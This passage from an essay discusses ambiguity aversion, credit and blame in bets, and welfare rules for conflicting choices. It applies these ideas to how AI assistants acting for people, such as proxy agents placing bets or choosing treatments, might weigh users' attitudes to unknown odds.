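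The main objection to such attitudes is that they can make people lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose someone holds two tickets on a ball drawn from the unknown box, one that pays $20 if the ball is red and one that pays $20 if it is green. Together the tickets are certain to pay $20. If the owner values each by its worst case, at $6, and sells them one at a time for $7 each, they have given up a guaranteed $20 for $14.

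A careful owner would avoid this loss. While they hold both tickets, selling one leaves them with an ambiguous bet worth $6 to them, so they should ask at least $14 for the first. The objection therefore applies to people who consider each bet alone. There may be many such people, since *Randomize at your own Risk* found that about half of its ambiguity-averse subjects treated their choices separately. An assistant that keeps track of everything a person holds could respect their dislike of ambiguity without making this mistake on their behalf.

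### When an assistant places the bet

If people bet for credit as well as money, as Heath and Tversky argue, preferring to bet on a familiar subject need not be an error or even an attitude to uncertainty. Pride and embarrassment are part of a bet's outcome, and a theory of what people want should count them. The best objection is that an economist can explain any choice by adding a feeling to one of the outcomes, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's learner can explain any behaviour with a suitable reward function. The explanation therefore needs independent support, such as evidence that the preference weakens when nobody will learn the result.

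Even if the feelings are real, they may depend on who makes the decision. In the earlier example, pride and embarrassment made a 60% chance of winning $20 on football worth $13.40 to an expert. The expert would therefore prefer it to a lottery with a 65% chance of the same prize, which is worth $13. If an assistant makes the forecast and places the bet, and the expert feels neither pride nor embarrassment about the result, the bet is worth only $12. An assistant that copies the expert's choices would then lose an average of $1 per bet compared with choosing the lottery.

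Copying can also go wrong for the novice. Embarrassment lowered the novice's value for the same football bet to $10.80, which is less than the $11 value of a lottery with a 55% chance of winning. If delegating the bet removes the embarrassment, the football bet is worth $12, and the assistant should choose it.

These conclusions are inferred from the credit-and-blame account, and the experiments on competence did not test them. Delegating a bet may not completely remove feelings of credit and blame. If the assistant backs an expert's own forecast, the expert can still take credit for calling the result, and a novice may feel foolish for having trusted the assistant. An experimenter could ask people to choose between familiar and unfamiliar bets for themselves, and then to instruct an assistant that uses either their forecasts or its own. If people prefer familiar bets because of the credit,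 that preference should be weakest when the assistant uses its own forecasts. If they prefer football bets because they enjoy following football, they might still want them in that case.

A patient who dislikes unknown odds should more often still dislike them after delegating the decision, because the patient still has to undergo the treatment. But part of that dislike may be fear of making the wrong decision. A third of the outpatients and spouses who considered the case of leg pain preferred to leave the choice to the physician, and some of them may have wanted to avoid blame. For such a patient, handing over the decision could remove the reason for refusing treatment B. The assistant would need to ask whether the patient objects to the treatment's uncertain record or to being responsible for choosing it.

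### When the setting changes the choice

Sorting attitudes into errors and values requires a judgement about what goes on in a person's mind. In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that relies on choices as far as possible, even when those choices conflict. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the setting that can affect a choice but that the person judging welfare considers irrelevant to how good the options are. Under this rule, one option is better for someone than another if they never choose the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If they sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, the rule doesn't rank them.

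Suppose a single student would offer the average prices from Fox and Tversky's two pricing conditions: $24.34 for the clear ticket and $14.85 for the vague one when pricing them together, and $17.94 and $18.42 when pricing them apart. If pricing together or apart counts as an ancillary condition, then under the rule the clear ticket is better for the student than any sum below $17.94, worse than any sum above $24.34, and unranked against sums in between. The vague ticket is unranked against sums between $14.85 and $18.42.

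The two ranges overlap, so the prices alone don't show which ticket is better. But the rule also uses direct choices between the tickets, and a student making such a choice can always compare the two. If the student takes the clear ticket every time, the rule ranks it higher, even though the separate prices are almost the same. The rule therefore gives great weight to the setting in which ambiguity aversion is strongest.

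Bernheim and Rangel allow an evaluator to exclude choices when other evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options. This makes the rule more useful but brings back the question it was meant to avoid. Trautmann and colleagues found that loss aversion distorts joint pricing, so a critic of ambiguity aversion could exclude it. A defender could instead exclude separate pricing, because people who see only the vague ticket overlook how little they know about it. The two exclusions give different estimates of how much the student values known odds.

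In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden questioned whether such an evaluator has anything to find. They objected that behavioural economists often picture a rational agent trapped inside a person, whose true preferences would emerge if psychological errors were removed. Someone might pick cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when it isn't. Even with greater intelligence and perfect attention, they would not learn which they really prefer, because wanting the cake more when it is at the front need not be a mistake in reasoning.

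Similarly, Fox and Tversky's students may have had no fixed view of what the vague ticket was worth before someone asked them. If so, a learner that subtracts the effect of comparison to find their true price would produce a price they never had in mind. The objection is weaker where people are wrong about a fact. A participant who thinks an uneven box makes a matching pair less likely has made an arithmetic mistake, and an assistant can correct it without assuming that they have a complete set of hidden preferences.

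Sugden recommends giving people opportunities to choose for themselves instead of working out what they would choose without errors. An assistant could follow this by offering both treatments and explaining the evidence. This approach would not help an assistant that has to act when it can't consult the person.

### How an AI agent should treat these attitudes

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act on people's values, have begun to face the same choice. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, consider AI agents that act for people with little supervision. In their example, Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have an even chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are certain of getting one at the other. Nate tries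 the fashionable restaurant, while Kate chooses the mediocre one. An agent given only their utilities and probabilities would send both to the fashionable restaurant.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design the agent. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developers set or tightly limit that attitude to produce good outcomes. They compare these agents with people who act for others, such as a personal assistant, who mostly follows the client's wishes, or a lawyer, who must also obey professional rules. They focus mainly on how much weight to give the worst outcomes, but they mention ambiguity aversion as another reason people avoid risky options.

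A proxy agent would choose treatment A for the patient, while a tool designed to maximise recoveries would choose B. A proxy that copied the football expert's choices, however, would back forecasts that no longer gave the expert any credit. To represent the expert well, it would have to know why they made those choices.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and these preferences change over time and across contexts. They also argue that a rational person need not obey expected utility theory, and that the theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards.

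This explains why an assistant shouldn't blindly copy the expert's bets, since a good assistant would care about the reason for them. But the standard would still have to specify what a good assistant does for someone who dislikes unknown odds. Patients, doctors and insurers may disagree about that, and a standard they agreed on could overrule a patient who still preferred the treatment with the longer record after careful thought.

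A more recent proposal is still to infer people's preferences, but without assuming that they can rank every pair of options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that people who compare a language model's answers usually have to pick one, even if they find the two impossible to compare. Someone who can't compare them may choose differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will appear irrational to an assistant that assumes they can rank everything. They also prove that when the person isn't fully rational, the assistant will remain under human supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what the person wants.

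A small improvement to one option can help distinguish a tie from an inability to compare. If a patient values treatments A and B equally, making A slightly cheaper should lead them to choose A. If they can't compare A's long record with B's promise as a new treatment, the same discount may make no difference. Levi's chooser is harder to recognise, because someone who settles every such case in favour of known odds will choose consistently, which looks to an assistant like a strong preference for A.

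Benavoli and colleagues' assistant learns the value of a whole action directly, without dividing it into probabilities and utilities. It therefore doesn't have to assume that a prize is worth the same whatever happens, as the economist wrongly did for the voter who needed money more if the mayor lost. But an assistant that learns only the value of whole actions can't tell whether the patient doubts treatment B or dislikes the missing information, and it can't leave out the expert's pride when it places the bet itself.
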